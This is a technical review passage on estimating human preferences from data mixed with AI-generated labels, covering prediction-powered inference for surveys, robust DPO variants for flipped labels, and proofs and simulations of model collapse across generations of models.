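The gains have been much smaller for opinion surveys. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied prediction-powered inference to 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which had 3,544 American respondents. Language models and conventional statistical models predicted answers from traits such as age, education, race and income, both for the respondents and for about 3.4 million people in census data. The researchers then used the real survey answers to correct the predictions.

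For average opinions, the best language model increased the effective sample by 2.8%, equivalent to about 100 extra respondents. A conventional model trained on earlier surveys increased it by 7.5%, or about 270 respondents. These gains correspond to correlations of roughly 0.17 and 0.26 under the formula above. For 46 questions from a health survey, the gains were 2.6% and 12.2%, respectively.

The language models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer among the strongest. A stronger model might do somewhat better, but the low correlation is probably due more to the inputs, since even the model trained on earlier survey answers gained little. Two people of the same age, education and income often disagree about politics. A model judge that reads the same answer as a human rater has much more information, so these results shouldn't be used to predict results on preference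 data.

Language models have a clearer advantage when nobody has past answers to a question to train on. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health correlated at 0.44 with the real answers. A conventional model needed about 1,000 training examples to reach a similar correlation.

The evidence for uncorrected simulations is less favourable. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 language models as substitutes for survey respondents. The best scored 0.81 on the benchmark's overall measure, against 0.82 for a statistical model built without data from the people it was imitating and 0.89 for real answers from the same people. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) finds that correcting simulated surveys with even a small number of human responses can reduce their biases. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), that study also shows that correction works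 best alongside better prompts and fine-tuning, and can't simply replace them.

A developer can also get more precise estimates from the same number of people by assigning more of them to the questions where the model's errors vary most. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide respondents between questions before any of them have answered. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one question and 1.5 on another, and 400 respondents will each answer one question. Assigning 100 to the first and 300 to the second makes the total variance of the two estimates 20% lower than an even split would.

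### Whose values a small sample represents

All of these methods assume the trusted sample is correct. If 30% of its "human" scores come from a chatbot that scores one point higher than people do, the estimate from prediction-powered inference will be 0.3 points too high, and adding more model labels won't fix the error. This is a realistic problem because many crowd workers have used language models for writing tasks. Supervised interviews would be safer but cost more, and archives from before 2022 don't contain opinions about later events.

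A sample of real people can still be unrepresentative. Wei and Zhu warn that prediction-powered inference doesn't by itself correct for people who refuse to answer or whom the survey never reaches. Suppose 60% of the public approves of a policy, but 75% of those who agree to take part do. With 500 participants, the estimate will be about 75%, give or take 4 points. Adding a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with the participants' answers would narrow the margin to less than 2 points, but the estimate would still be about 75%.

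In the crowdsourcing proofs, the choice of trusted people determines who counts as reliable. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable workers as those who broadly agree with the manager, so a sincere worker with different values counts as unreliable, just as a saboteur does. Meister and Valiant see this dependence on the trusted people as an advantage, since a company could use the same survey to learn about students one day and pensioners the next. But a developer who wanted to learn human values in general, and used its own staff as the trusted sample, would recover the values of people like its staff. The untrusted data would not correct for this, even if most of the humans in it disagreed with the staff.

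Small samples are especially unreliable for minority groups. A random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The overall correction can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model scores 0.2 points too high for 90% of people and 1.8 points too low for the other 10%, its average error is zero. Prediction-powered inference would correctly leave the overall average unchanged, but the model's scores for the smaller group would still be 1.8 points too low.

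The remedy is to estimate a separate correction for each group, which requires enough trusted people in each. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum, because the number depends on the response rate, how much opinions vary and which subgroup the researcher wants to study. If each group needs 500 people, 20 groups need 10,000. The developer also has to decide which groups to include.

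## Proofs and tests when the errors follow a known pattern

A developer without a trusted sample may still know something about how the errors arise. The errors might be unrelated to what people were judging, or they might be copies of a particular model's preferences. The one-half limit assumes arbitrary contamination, so it may not apply when the developer has this kind of knowledge.

### Errors unrelated to the features

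In the regression model of d'Orsi and colleagues, someone fixes the errors in all the scores before chance determines the answers' features. An observation counts as clean if its error is at most 1 in size. d'Orsi and colleagues use the Huber loss to estimate how much each feature adds to a score. They prove that, with d normally distributed features, the fit succeeds once the number of observations n exceeds a constant times

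d / h²

The squared error is then at most of order d/(h²n), and no method can improve on either expression by more than a constant factor. At h = 0.05, reaching a given accuracy takes about 400 times as many observations as with clean data. With 100 features and a million observations, h can fall to around 1%, ignoring the constant.

A case with one feature shows why a corrupted majority does so little damage. Suppose people add β points for each unit of politeness, where politeness is measured from the average and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Dividing each score by the answer's politeness gives β plus the error divided by the politeness. The error was set before the politeness, so this second term is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large the error is. The clean ratios cluster around β, and the corrupted ones fall above and below it about equally often.

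With 10,000 scores, of which 500 are clean, chance typically puts about 97 more of the corrupted ratios on one side of β than on the other. This shifts the median of all the ratios toward that side, past about 49 clean ratios, or a fifth of the clean ratios there. With a million scores and the same share clean, the median shifts past only a fiftieth of them. D'Orsi and colleagues extend this method to many features with a fast algorithm that takes the median ratio for each feature, subtracts the fitted part from the scores and repeats on fresh data.

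The limit disappears because the errors don't depend on the features. This condition holds for a judge who gives every answer two points too many or one who enters random numbers, but not for a judge with different tastes. If people add one point per unit of politeness and AI judges add three, all the AI ratios are close to 3, above the human value of 1. Once h is below one half, the median is also close to 3.

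A second version of the theorem allows almost any fixed set of features, but the errors must be independent of one another and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each feature must also vary across more than about d/h² observations, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and h = 0.05, that is 40,000 observations. If euthanasia comes up in only 200 answers out of a million, the theorem doesn't cover what people think about it, because bad scores could overwhelm all 200.

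d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers*, reduce the data needed when only k of the d features matter. The requirement becomes roughly k·log(d)/h². For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is about 37,000 observations at h = 0.05, instead of 4 million. They also treat large square tables, which could hold many people's ratings of many statements. If r underlying attitudes explain the true ratings, the clean share has to exceed about √(r/n) for a table with n rows, or 2% for four attitudes and 10,000 rows. But the errors in different cells must be independent, and an AI respondent who fills in a whole row with one consistent persona would violate that.

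### Randomly flipped preferences

Comparisons have a simpler error pattern. If people prefer A to B with probability P, random flips at a rate of ε give A a win rate of

Q = (1 − 2ε)·P + ε

The developer observes Q and can solve for P:

P = (Q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The division also magnifies the sampling error in Q. Estimating P as precisely as we could without label errors takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, and somewhat more if people strongly prefer one answer.

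| Flip rate ε | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 60%, if known | 25 times |
| 90%, if known | 1.6 times |

Labels become informative again when more than half of them are wrong. For example, a developer who knows that 90% are wrong can flip them all and have only 10% wrong. But the developer has to know whether the error rate is above or below one half, since a 90% flip rate with one set of preferences produces the same data as a 10% flip rate with the opposite set.

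A less serious mistake about ε changes the strength of the estimated preference but not its direction. If P is 0.73 and ε is 0.4, A wins 54.6% of the time. A developer who assumes ε is 0.3 will estimate P at 0.62, and one who assumes 0.45 will estimate it at 0.96, so both will still conclude that people prefer A.

### Why strong preferences are fragile

Bradley–Terry scores are much more sensitive to flipped labels when people nearly always agree. A 73% preference corresponds to a gap of 1 between the scores, and flipping 1% of the labels reduces the gap to 0.98. For a 99.9% preference, the same flip rate reduces the gap from 6.9 to 4.5.

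Uneven label flips can change the predicted order of answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose people prefer A to B 99.9% of the time and C to B 99% of the time. The model then predicts that they would prefer A to C 91% of the time. If someone flips 1% of the labels on the first pair and leaves the second alone, the prediction drops to 48%, which reverses the order. The error bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for DPO has the same weakness, because it grows exponentially with the largest gap in scores that the model can represent.

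### Labels that copy a model's preferences

AI judges rarely flip human preferences at random. It is more realistic to suppose that they have preferences of their own. If a person supplies each label with probability h, and otherwise a model that prefers A with probability q does so, A wins with probability

Q = h·P + (1 − h)·q

The value of h at which A loses its majority need not be one half. Suppose people prefer A 60% of the time and the model prefers it 30% of the time. A then loses its majority once h falls below two thirds. At h = 0.6, A wins only 48% of the comparisons, even though people supplied most of them.

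A single flip rate can't describe this pattern. At h = 0.4, A wins 42% of the time, the same result as flipping 90% of the human labels on that pair. On another pair, where the model agrees with people, the equivalent flip rate is zero. The average flip rate over a whole dataset might be low even though the rate is above one half on the questions where people and models disagree.

If the developer knows both q and h, the human preference is

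P = (Q − (1 − h)·q) / h

Dividing by h multiplies the data needed for the same precision by about 1/h², however small h is. Estimating one preference to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 human labels. At h = 0.05, it would take about 150,000 pooled labels. If each label came with a reliable record of who made it, about 7,700 would be enough, since 5% of them, or about 380, would be human. Not knowing which labels are human therefore multiplies the data needed by a further 1/h.

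The requirement to know q is harder to meet. An error in q changes the estimate of P by (1 − h)/h times the size of that error, in the opposite direction.

| Human share h | Data needed | Error in P if q is off by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1 point |
| 0.2 | 25 times | 4 points |
| 0.05 | 400 times | 19 points |

With P = 0.6, q = 0.3 and h = 0.05, A wins 31.5% of the time. A developer who believes that q is 0.31 will calculate that people prefer A only 41% of the time and get the order wrong. Collecting more labels won't help, because the error comes from the wrong value of q. A developer who has q right but thinks that h is 0.1 will estimate P at 45% and also get the order wrong.

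When one known model made all the synthetic labels, the developer can measure q by giving it the same comparisons again. But the answers depend on the model's version and instructions, which a crowd worker who secretly uses a chatbot won't report. If several models made the labels, q is the average of their individual values, weighted by how many labels each one supplied. A trusted human sample can help estimate q, but its size limits the precision of the estimate. The formula is therefore useful for a dataset whose synthetic part the developer made or documented, and much less useful for a dataset of unknown origin.

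### Correcting DPO for a known flip rate

Most methods that researchers have tested on language models assume that errors flip the recorded preference. DPO's loss for a comparison is −log p, where p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the recorded preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. This loss weights the comparison's gradient in proportion to 1 − p, so the comparisons with the lowest p get the most weight, which is a problem if they are mistakes.

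Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace the loss with

[−(1 − ε)·log p + ε·log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. They call the method robust DPO. For a simplified class of models, they prove that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times the data, as in the table of flip rates above.

In their hardest test, they trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier's preferences as the true ones and flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. With the flipped labels, DPO reached 0.88, and conservative DPO, an older correction that blends each label with its opposite, reached 0.83.

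The advantage was much smaller when other researchers tried the method at the same flip rate. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), models trained on Anthropic's human comparisons ranked two answers correctly 57.1% of the time with robust DPO and 55.2% with DPO. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), robust DPO did slightly worse than DPO on multilingual dialogue. Part of the reason may be that the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the pull of every comparison, right or wrong. At ε = 0.4 it adds 2, while the pull in DPO never exceeds 1. The wrong pulls cancel out on average, but they add a lot of noise in a finite dataset.

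### Discounting comparisons that the model contradicts

Other methods try to identify mislabeled comparisons by treating a conflict between a label and the model's current prediction as evidence of a mistake.

R³M, from Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, gives each comparison its own adjustable shift δ. If m is the gap in scores behind p, the loss is

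−log σ(m + δ) + λ·|δ|

where σ is the logistic function and λ sets the price of a shift. The best δ can be worked out exactly, and it limits the pull of any comparison to λ, much as the Huber loss limits the pull of a distant score. Individual errors can be systematic, but there must be few of them. The guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that their share tends to zero. A synthetic share that stays constant or rises doesn't meet that condition.

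Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, needs no flip rate. Its loss for the whole dataset is

−β′ · log(average of p^(1/β′))

With the default setting β′ = 1, the pull of a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p). A label to which the model assigns a 1% probability has a pull of 0.99 in DPO but only about 0.01 here, apart from a rescaling that is the same for every comparison. Wu and colleagues present the method as protection against a worst case, but in effect it favours comparisons with labels to which the model already assigns a high probability. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, it ranked 58.8% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 preferred its replies to the dataset's preferred ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO.

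Fujisawa and colleagues' Hölder-DPO has the loss

−(1 + γ)·p^γ + γ·p^(1+γ)

where γ is usually 2. The pull is then 6p²(1 − p)², which is 0.375 for an evenly balanced comparison and 0.0006 for a label to which the model gives a 1% chance. Robust statisticians call such a loss redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier DPO variant has this property, although Wu and colleagues' formula makes the pull in Dr. DPO fade to zero too. In the multilingual test, with 40% flips and an 8-billion-parameter model, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 60.6% and DPO 58.0%.

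Hölder-DPO assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong and that the correct model would give every wrong label a negligible probability. The second assumption fails when people simply disagree. If people prefer A 73% of the time, the correct model gives a label for B a 27% probability, and many such labels are honest.

The newest method, from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, can reverse a label as well as ignore it. Each comparison has a weight w between 0 and 1, and its loss is

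−log(w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p)) + a penalty for lowering w

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 removes the comparison's influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the comparison. Training starts from an ordinary DPO model and then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. The penalty stops rising once the weight is low enough, so the weight on a strongly contradicted label can fall to 0.

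Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well flips can be detected when each comparison has only one label. If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew that people prefer A 73% of the time would be wrong 27% of the time about whether it was flipped. Finding every flip in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons requires score gaps of about 10, where people prefer the same option about 99.995% of the time.

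Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels flipped, and used a reward model to compare each method's answers with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels. At 30% flips, reliability weighting won 55.1% of the time, DPO 34.5%, and robust DPO 40.0%, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. An earlier method, PLC-DPO, did about as well as reliability weighting. The weights identified flips only roughly, falling below 1 for about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. The paper's main theorems don't cover the settings used in this experiment.

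### Mistakes that follow a feature

Almost all of the language-model tests flip labels at random, which is the easy case. Two other sets of experiments use errors closer to those of a judge with its own preferences.

Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons with known true weights on each feature, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. They measured the angle between the true weights and the fitted ones, which depends on the relative importance of the features and not on the overall scale. These are the averages, converted to degrees:

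| Training labels | Correct labels | DPO | Reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9° | 22° | 22° |
| Flips tied to an irrelevant feature | 9° | 34° | 32° |

With random flips, reliability weighting reduced the total error by 40% compared with DPO, but nearly all of that reduction came from correcting the scale. When the flips followed a feature, as they would with an AI judge that favours long answers, it removed only a small part of the error in direction, though it was still the best of the seven methods in that test.

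Bukharin and colleagues used simulated robots and treated the environment's real reward as the truth. In one condition, they reversed the labels on the pairs where the better choice was most obvious. At the highest rate, which works out to 25% of the pairs, a running robot trained with the standard method achieved 9% of the return it would have had with the true reward, and one trained with R³M achieved 21%. At a rate of 6.25%, both methods stayed at 90% or above.

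FA-DPO is probably the closest existing approach to the formula with q. It predicts the chance of a flip from the features of each comparison. According to Luo and colleagues, its estimates converge on the truth only if the model of the flips is correct. The formula with q has the same difficulty, because it requires knowing q.

### The one test above one half

Among these methods, only DPO-PRO has published win rates for a flip rate above one half. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for comparisons that come with a share of votes v for answer A instead of a single label. If p now stands for the model's probability that A wins, the loss is

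−v̂·log p − (1 − v̂)·log(1 − p)

where v̂ is the vote share after moving it against the model's current view by √(ρ·v·(1 − v)). The developer chooses ρ. The assumption is that the recorded votes may be off by a limited amount in the most harmful direction. A unanimous vote doesn't move at all, so with one label per comparison the method is the same as DPO.

Kim and colleagues mixed each vote share with its opposite to simulate flip rates of 30% and 60%. The table shows their results at 60% beside a demanding test of each other method. Win rates are comparable only within a row, because the opponents and judges differ between rows.

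| Method | Flip rate | Measure | Result | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 40% | Average reward, film reviews | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| R³M | 25%, clearest pairs | Share of ideal return, running robot | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Dr. DPO | 40% | Win rate, dialogue | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 40% | Win rate, multilingual dialogue | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| Reliability weighting | 30% | Win rate against DPO on clean labels | 55.1% | 34.5% |
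| DPO-PRO | 60% | Win rate, UltraFeedback | 24.1% | 21.8% |

DPO had won 29.8% with no flips, so at a 60% flip rate DPO-PRO lost less than DPO but did not recover the true preferences. This follows from the formula. At that flip rate, every vote share in the experiment lies between 40% and 60%, usually on the wrong side of one half. The best result in the table used ρ = 0.1, which lets each share move by about 15 points. The possible range then always includes 50%, so the safest prediction for every pair is that either answer is equally likely to win. At best, the method learns nothing and leaves the model as it was, which is better than learning the reverse of the truth. This caution hurts performance at lower flip rates. At 30%, Dr. DPO won 29.1%, DPO 28.2% and the best version of DPO-PRO 27.8%, although Kim and colleagues describe their method as ahead at every noise level on this measure.

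The vote shares in this experiment were exact, so a developer who knew that the flip rate was 60% could have used the formula for P to recover the original shares exactly. Robust DPO's loss also works for flip rates above one half if ε is correct, because it is then equivalent to reversing every label and correcting for the remaining flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' proof and experiments don't cover flip rates above one half.

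Reversing every label and replacing each weight w with 1 − w leaves the reliability-weighting objective unchanged, so the data alone can't determine whether 30% or 70% of the labels are wrong. Starting from a DPO model resolves this by assuming that most labels are correct. Luo and colleagues' consistency theorem requires a starting model that already points in nearly the right direction and score gaps that grow with the dataset, but it doesn't require most labels to be correct. Plain DPO provides such a starting model when the flips are a random minority, but even a minority of flips can spoil it if they depend on the features. Starting from trusted human data might work even when most labels are corrupted, though nobody has tested that here.

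### When AI judges define the mistakes

In most of the language-model tests, another AI system judged the answers. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used a sentiment classifier, Kim and colleagues mainly used reward models, as did Luo and colleagues, and the others used GPT-4 or Claude 3. UltraFeedback's original labels also came from GPT-4. The main exception is Wu and colleagues' ranking accuracy, which they measured against the human choices in Anthropic's data. These experiments show how well a method can recover a set of preferences after random errors are added, but not whether it can separate human preferences from a model's.

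Some of the win rates are also hard to interpret. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% of the labels flipped, while its accuracy at ranking answers fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, on setting priorities for a maternal health programme, DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean labels to 63.9% with 30% flipped. Random flips can't add information about what anyone prefers, so these increases must come from chance or from something else that the judge rewards.

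The methods also give different estimates of how many real labels are wrong. Bukharin and colleagues applied R³M to Anthropic's human comparisons without adding any flips, and it marked 1.2% of them as outliers. Fujisawa and colleagues estimated that about 25% of the labels in the same collection were wrong, but their estimate depends on the setting γ. In the film-review test, where the true rate was 40%, the estimate was 24% with γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8.

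Removing the suspected mistakes from Anthropic's data improved the win rates of several methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. In many of the removed comparisons, both answers gave the information that a harmful request asked for, so annotators had no good option. Those comparisons may well be poor training data. But Bukharin and colleagues found that Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that R³M had marked, and the same would happen with sincere human preferences that models don't share. If most of the labels came from AI judges, the model in training would learn to agree with those judges, and a method that discounts labels the model disagrees with would discount human labels that differ from theirs.

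## Proofs and simulations of models trained on earlier models' output

So far, the source of the synthetic data has stayed the same while a learner tried to work around it. In practice, one model's output often ends up in the next model's training data, so an error can fade, persist or grow over generations. The human share h strongly affects which of these happens.

### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their best-known account in *Nature* in 2024. They studied chains of models, each trained only on the output of the one before. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that Shumailov's team found collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model, and traced it to three kinds of error: a finite sample leaves things out, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution,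 and training may not find the best approximation the model can represent.

Sampling error alone can make models drift away from the original data. Suppose 100 people score a proposal, a model fits a normal distribution to their scores and generates 100 new ones, the next model learns from those, and so on. Every generation adds sampling error to the average, so after 100 generations the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. The scores also bunch together, with their standard deviation typically falling to about 60% of the original after 100 generations and to 8% after 500.

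Rare opinions disappear in the same way. A sample of 100 can easily miss a view that 2% of people hold, and a model that only copies the proportions in its training data cannot bring it back. When each model is trained on a sample of the previous model's output, the view eventually dies out in 98% of such chains and becomes unanimous in the other 2%. No model in the chain is biased against the view, and the view's average share across many chains stays at 2% in every generation.

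Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare outputs early collapse. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data. Early collapse is harder to notice in value learning, because the average opinion can look right long after minority views have disappeared.

### Keeping the old data

These chains discard all earlier data in every round, which is not how the web works. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of replacing earlier data and adding to it. They could calculate the outcome exactly for linear regression. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's error.

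| Training data for each new model | Human share in round t | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic data only | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Latest synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 0 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1/t | 1.55 | 1.63 |

When data accumulates, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded even as h falls towards zero. This is consistent with the one-half limit because that limit concerns arbitrary data, whereas the synthetic data here faithfully imitates all the earlier data. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same constant well beyond linear regression.

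Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained chains of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output made the next model worse at predicting the original stories, but adding the output to them did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so h was zero from the start. The experiment shows that a chain of models can avoid getting worse at predicting its original data, even when that data is synthetic.

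The results for images were less reassuring. In a chain of image models trained on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even though the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. If the same thing happened with text, models would lose unusual views while keeping common ones.

A limited computing budget can also bring back some of the damage. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each generation on a fixed-size subset, and performance declined slowly.

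In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) identify conditions under which accumulation is safe. They study maximum likelihood, the standard method, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Each round adds n samples from the latest model to all the earlier data. If small changes in the parameters always make small changes in the model's probabilities, the error stays of order 1/√n, even after so many rounds that h, the human share of the data, is practically zero. The sample size n must grow with the number of rounds, but only about as fast as the fourth power of the logarithm of that number. The proof again relies on the sum of 1/i², because round i moves the parameters by about 1/i of that round's sampling noise.

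Without smoothness, a chain can collapse in the second round. In Barzilai and Shamir's example, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also place a little probability between 2 and 3, including a spike at any point there that gets narrower as its weight increases. The first model is almost perfect but leaves a probability of around 1/(4n) for values between 2 and 3. In about one run in five, at least one of its n samples lands there. The second model can then give the training data an extremely high probability by putting a heavy, narrow spike on that point. This moves a noticeable share of the probability to a value that never occurs in the real data, even though all the real data is still in the training set.

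Barzilai and Shamir built this example to be extreme. They doubt that collapse this fast can happen without such sensitivity, and they argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. Still, their result shows that keeping the human data does not by itself guarantee that collapse is avoided.

On the web, many models also train on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents these models as a network and finds that a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model with no stable source. A model that trains only on a stable model's output does not collapse, even though its own h is zero.

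### Disputes over the word "collapse"

Some of the apparent disagreement about whether collapse is likely comes from different uses of the word. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) documents several definitions, sometimes more than one in the same paper. Shumailov and colleagues, for instance, define early and late collapse but also prove that error grows without limit along a chain of models, which fits neither definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four phenomena called collapse, of which their proof rules out only the first: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to a few typical examples, output that becomes uniform, and artifacts that each generation amplifies.

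Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if more data no longer improves it. They study regression on a single mixture of human data and synthetic data from a fixed source that follows a slightly wrong rule. The squared error then can't fall below about

(1 − h)²·c²

where c measures how wrong the source is. They report that one synthetic example in a thousand can be enough to cause collapse in this sense. With c = 1, however, the floor would be one millionth. If the squared error on clean data were 1/n, a developer would need around a million examples to notice the floor at all.

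Barzilai and Shamir point out that the synthetic source in this setting never learns. It makes the same mistake every time, whereas each model's errors in an accumulating chain come from sampling and tend to cancel out. For value learning, it matters in practice which case describes language models better. Researchers have found consistent biases in these models' output, which suggests that the fixed source describes them at least partly.

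### New human data in every round

Chains that start with human data and never receive more can at best preserve what they began with. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, let new human data arrive in every round. The first round is entirely human. After that, people supply a fraction h of each batch, the latest model supplies the rest, and the learner can't tell which is which. (Their α is the synthetic share, 1 − h.)

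They start with the simplest learner, which averages everything it has seen. Let V be the variance of that average after t rounds, as a multiple of its variance after the first. They prove that

V(t) = (1 − h/t)²·V(t − 1) + 1/t²

The last term is the sampling noise in the new batch. The bracket shows how the old error changes. The human part of the batch moves the average back towards the truth, while the synthetic part repeats the average the learner already had, so only a fraction h/t of the old error disappears in each round.

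Over many rounds, the old errors shrink as t^(−2h) and the new noise averages out as 1/t. The slower of the two sets the rate, so the variance falls as 1/t when h is above one half and as t^(−2h) when h is below it. At exactly one half, the formula gives (log t)/t, although the paper's simplified bound omits the logarithm. One half is a critical value here too, but falling below it only slows learning.

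When most of the text is human-written, the synthetic text raises the variance moderately. In the long run the variance is about 1/((2h − 1)t), where h is the human share. At h = 0.75, close to the share Visokay and colleagues measured for web pages, this is 2/t, compared with 1.33/t for a learner who could pick out the human text.

The plain average is a poor choice when h is very low. At h = 0, its variance ends up at 1.64, while a learner who used only the first round would stay at 1. Amin and colleagues prove that giving each later round a weight of h, relative to 1 for the first, beats the plain average when h is close enough to zero. They also prove that no weighting can improve on the 1/t rate for normally distributed data.

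### How a wrong guess can become permanent

Each correction moves an average part of the way toward the right value, but a rule that sorts cases into acceptable and unacceptable must give each case one label or the other. Amin and colleagues show that such a rule can keep giving the wrong label forever.

The learner picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on all the data so far, a method called empirical risk minimization. Each round has n examples. Two kinds of case are common, and a third is rare, with a frequency of 1/n. For large n, the first human dataset has about a 37% chance of not including the rare case, which leaves the learner to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, its labels in the next round will repeat the mistake, while people label the same case correctly with probability h.

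The proof uses a running count that starts at zero, rises by 1 whenever the model labels a rare case, and falls by 1 whenever a person does. While the count is positive, wrong labels outnumber right ones, so the next model makes the same mistake. The count is a random walk that falls with probability h, the chance that a person labels a given rare case, and rises with probability 1 − h. If h is at least one half, the walk is certain to return to zero eventually. Once correct labels are in the majority, the model's own labels are correct too, so the error never recurs.

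If h is below one half, the walk drifts upwards and may never return. By a standard result on random walks, the chance that the count becomes positive at the first step and stays positive forever is

1 − 2h

That is 60% at h = 0.2 and 90% at h = 0.05. No amount of new data helps in those cases, because most of it comes from models that have learned the mistake.

The proven loss is small because only one case in n is wrong. The lower bound on the expected error is (1 − 2h)/(8n), which is less than one in ten thousand at h = 0.2 and n = 1,000. But an average error rate gives little weight to rare cases, and some rare moral questions are important. If the earliest human data happened to leave one out, the first model's guess could become the accepted answer.

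### Two algorithms that recover

Amin and colleagues give two algorithms that eventually learn the correct rule whenever h is above zero. The simpler one occasionally releases a model that answers at random. In the next round, the synthetic labels are coin flips, so each label is correct with probability

h + (1 − h)/2

or 52.5% at h = 0.05. This turns a consistent error into random flips, and the learner can recover the rule by training only on the rounds that follow a random model. Its error falls roughly as t^(−1/4). With 1,000 examples per round, it would release about six random models in the first 10,000 rounds. Amin and colleagues themselves call this step unrealistic.

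The other algorithm compares each new label with the previous model's answer to the same question. If they differ, a person must have supplied the label, so the previous model was wrong. If they agree, the label could have come from a person or the model, so it provides little information. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of cases and h = 0.05. One label in a thousand will contradict it, so 100,000 labels will contain about 100 corrections. The algorithm keeps the same model until it has enough corrections, then learns which kinds of case they come from. It reverses the model's answers in those cases and starts again with half the target error.

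The model's error falls roughly as t^(−1/2) for any h above zero, and the data it needs is proportional to 1/h. Progress slows as the model improves, because a better model receives fewer corrections. A developer who cared only about the final model could therefore learn faster by keeping a bad model in use until the final one is ready.

This method needs the previous model. The proof also requires the exact contamination rate, which determines how long to wait between updates. A developer could estimate the rate by releasing one model that always answers yes and another that always answers no. Any answer that contradicts the released model must come from a human, and over the two rounds these answers would add up to about h times the number of examples in one round.

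It also assumes that one known model wrote all the synthetic labels and that people always give the correct answer. On the open web, a label that contradicts one company's model may come from another company's model. Where people disagree, a label that contradicts the model may only reflect a minority view. Amin and colleagues leave open the case in which no rule fits all the human labels.

### A million times as many rounds

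Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study models that learn a whole distribution. As in the previous setting, each round adds new human data and output from the latest model, and the learner trains on everything so far. (Their α is the human share, h.) Suppose that on clean data the learner's error would fall as n^(−p) with n examples, where p is often one half. They prove that after t rounds the error is at most of order

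t^(−min(p, h))

with an additional log t when p and h are equal.

The h in this formula comes from balancing two factors. A new model's error, apart from its own sampling error, is 1 − h times the average error of all earlier models. If errors have been falling as t^(−a), their average is about 1/(1 − a) times the latest one. The two factors cancel when (1 − h)/(1 − a) = 1, so a = h.

This agrees with the result for averages. Typical error is the square root of variance, so Amin and colleagues' t^(−2h) becomes t^(−h), and 1/t becomes t^(−1/2). Wang and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, but the exact formula for averages shows that plain training can be this slow. The table applies that formula, with the error after the first round set to 1.

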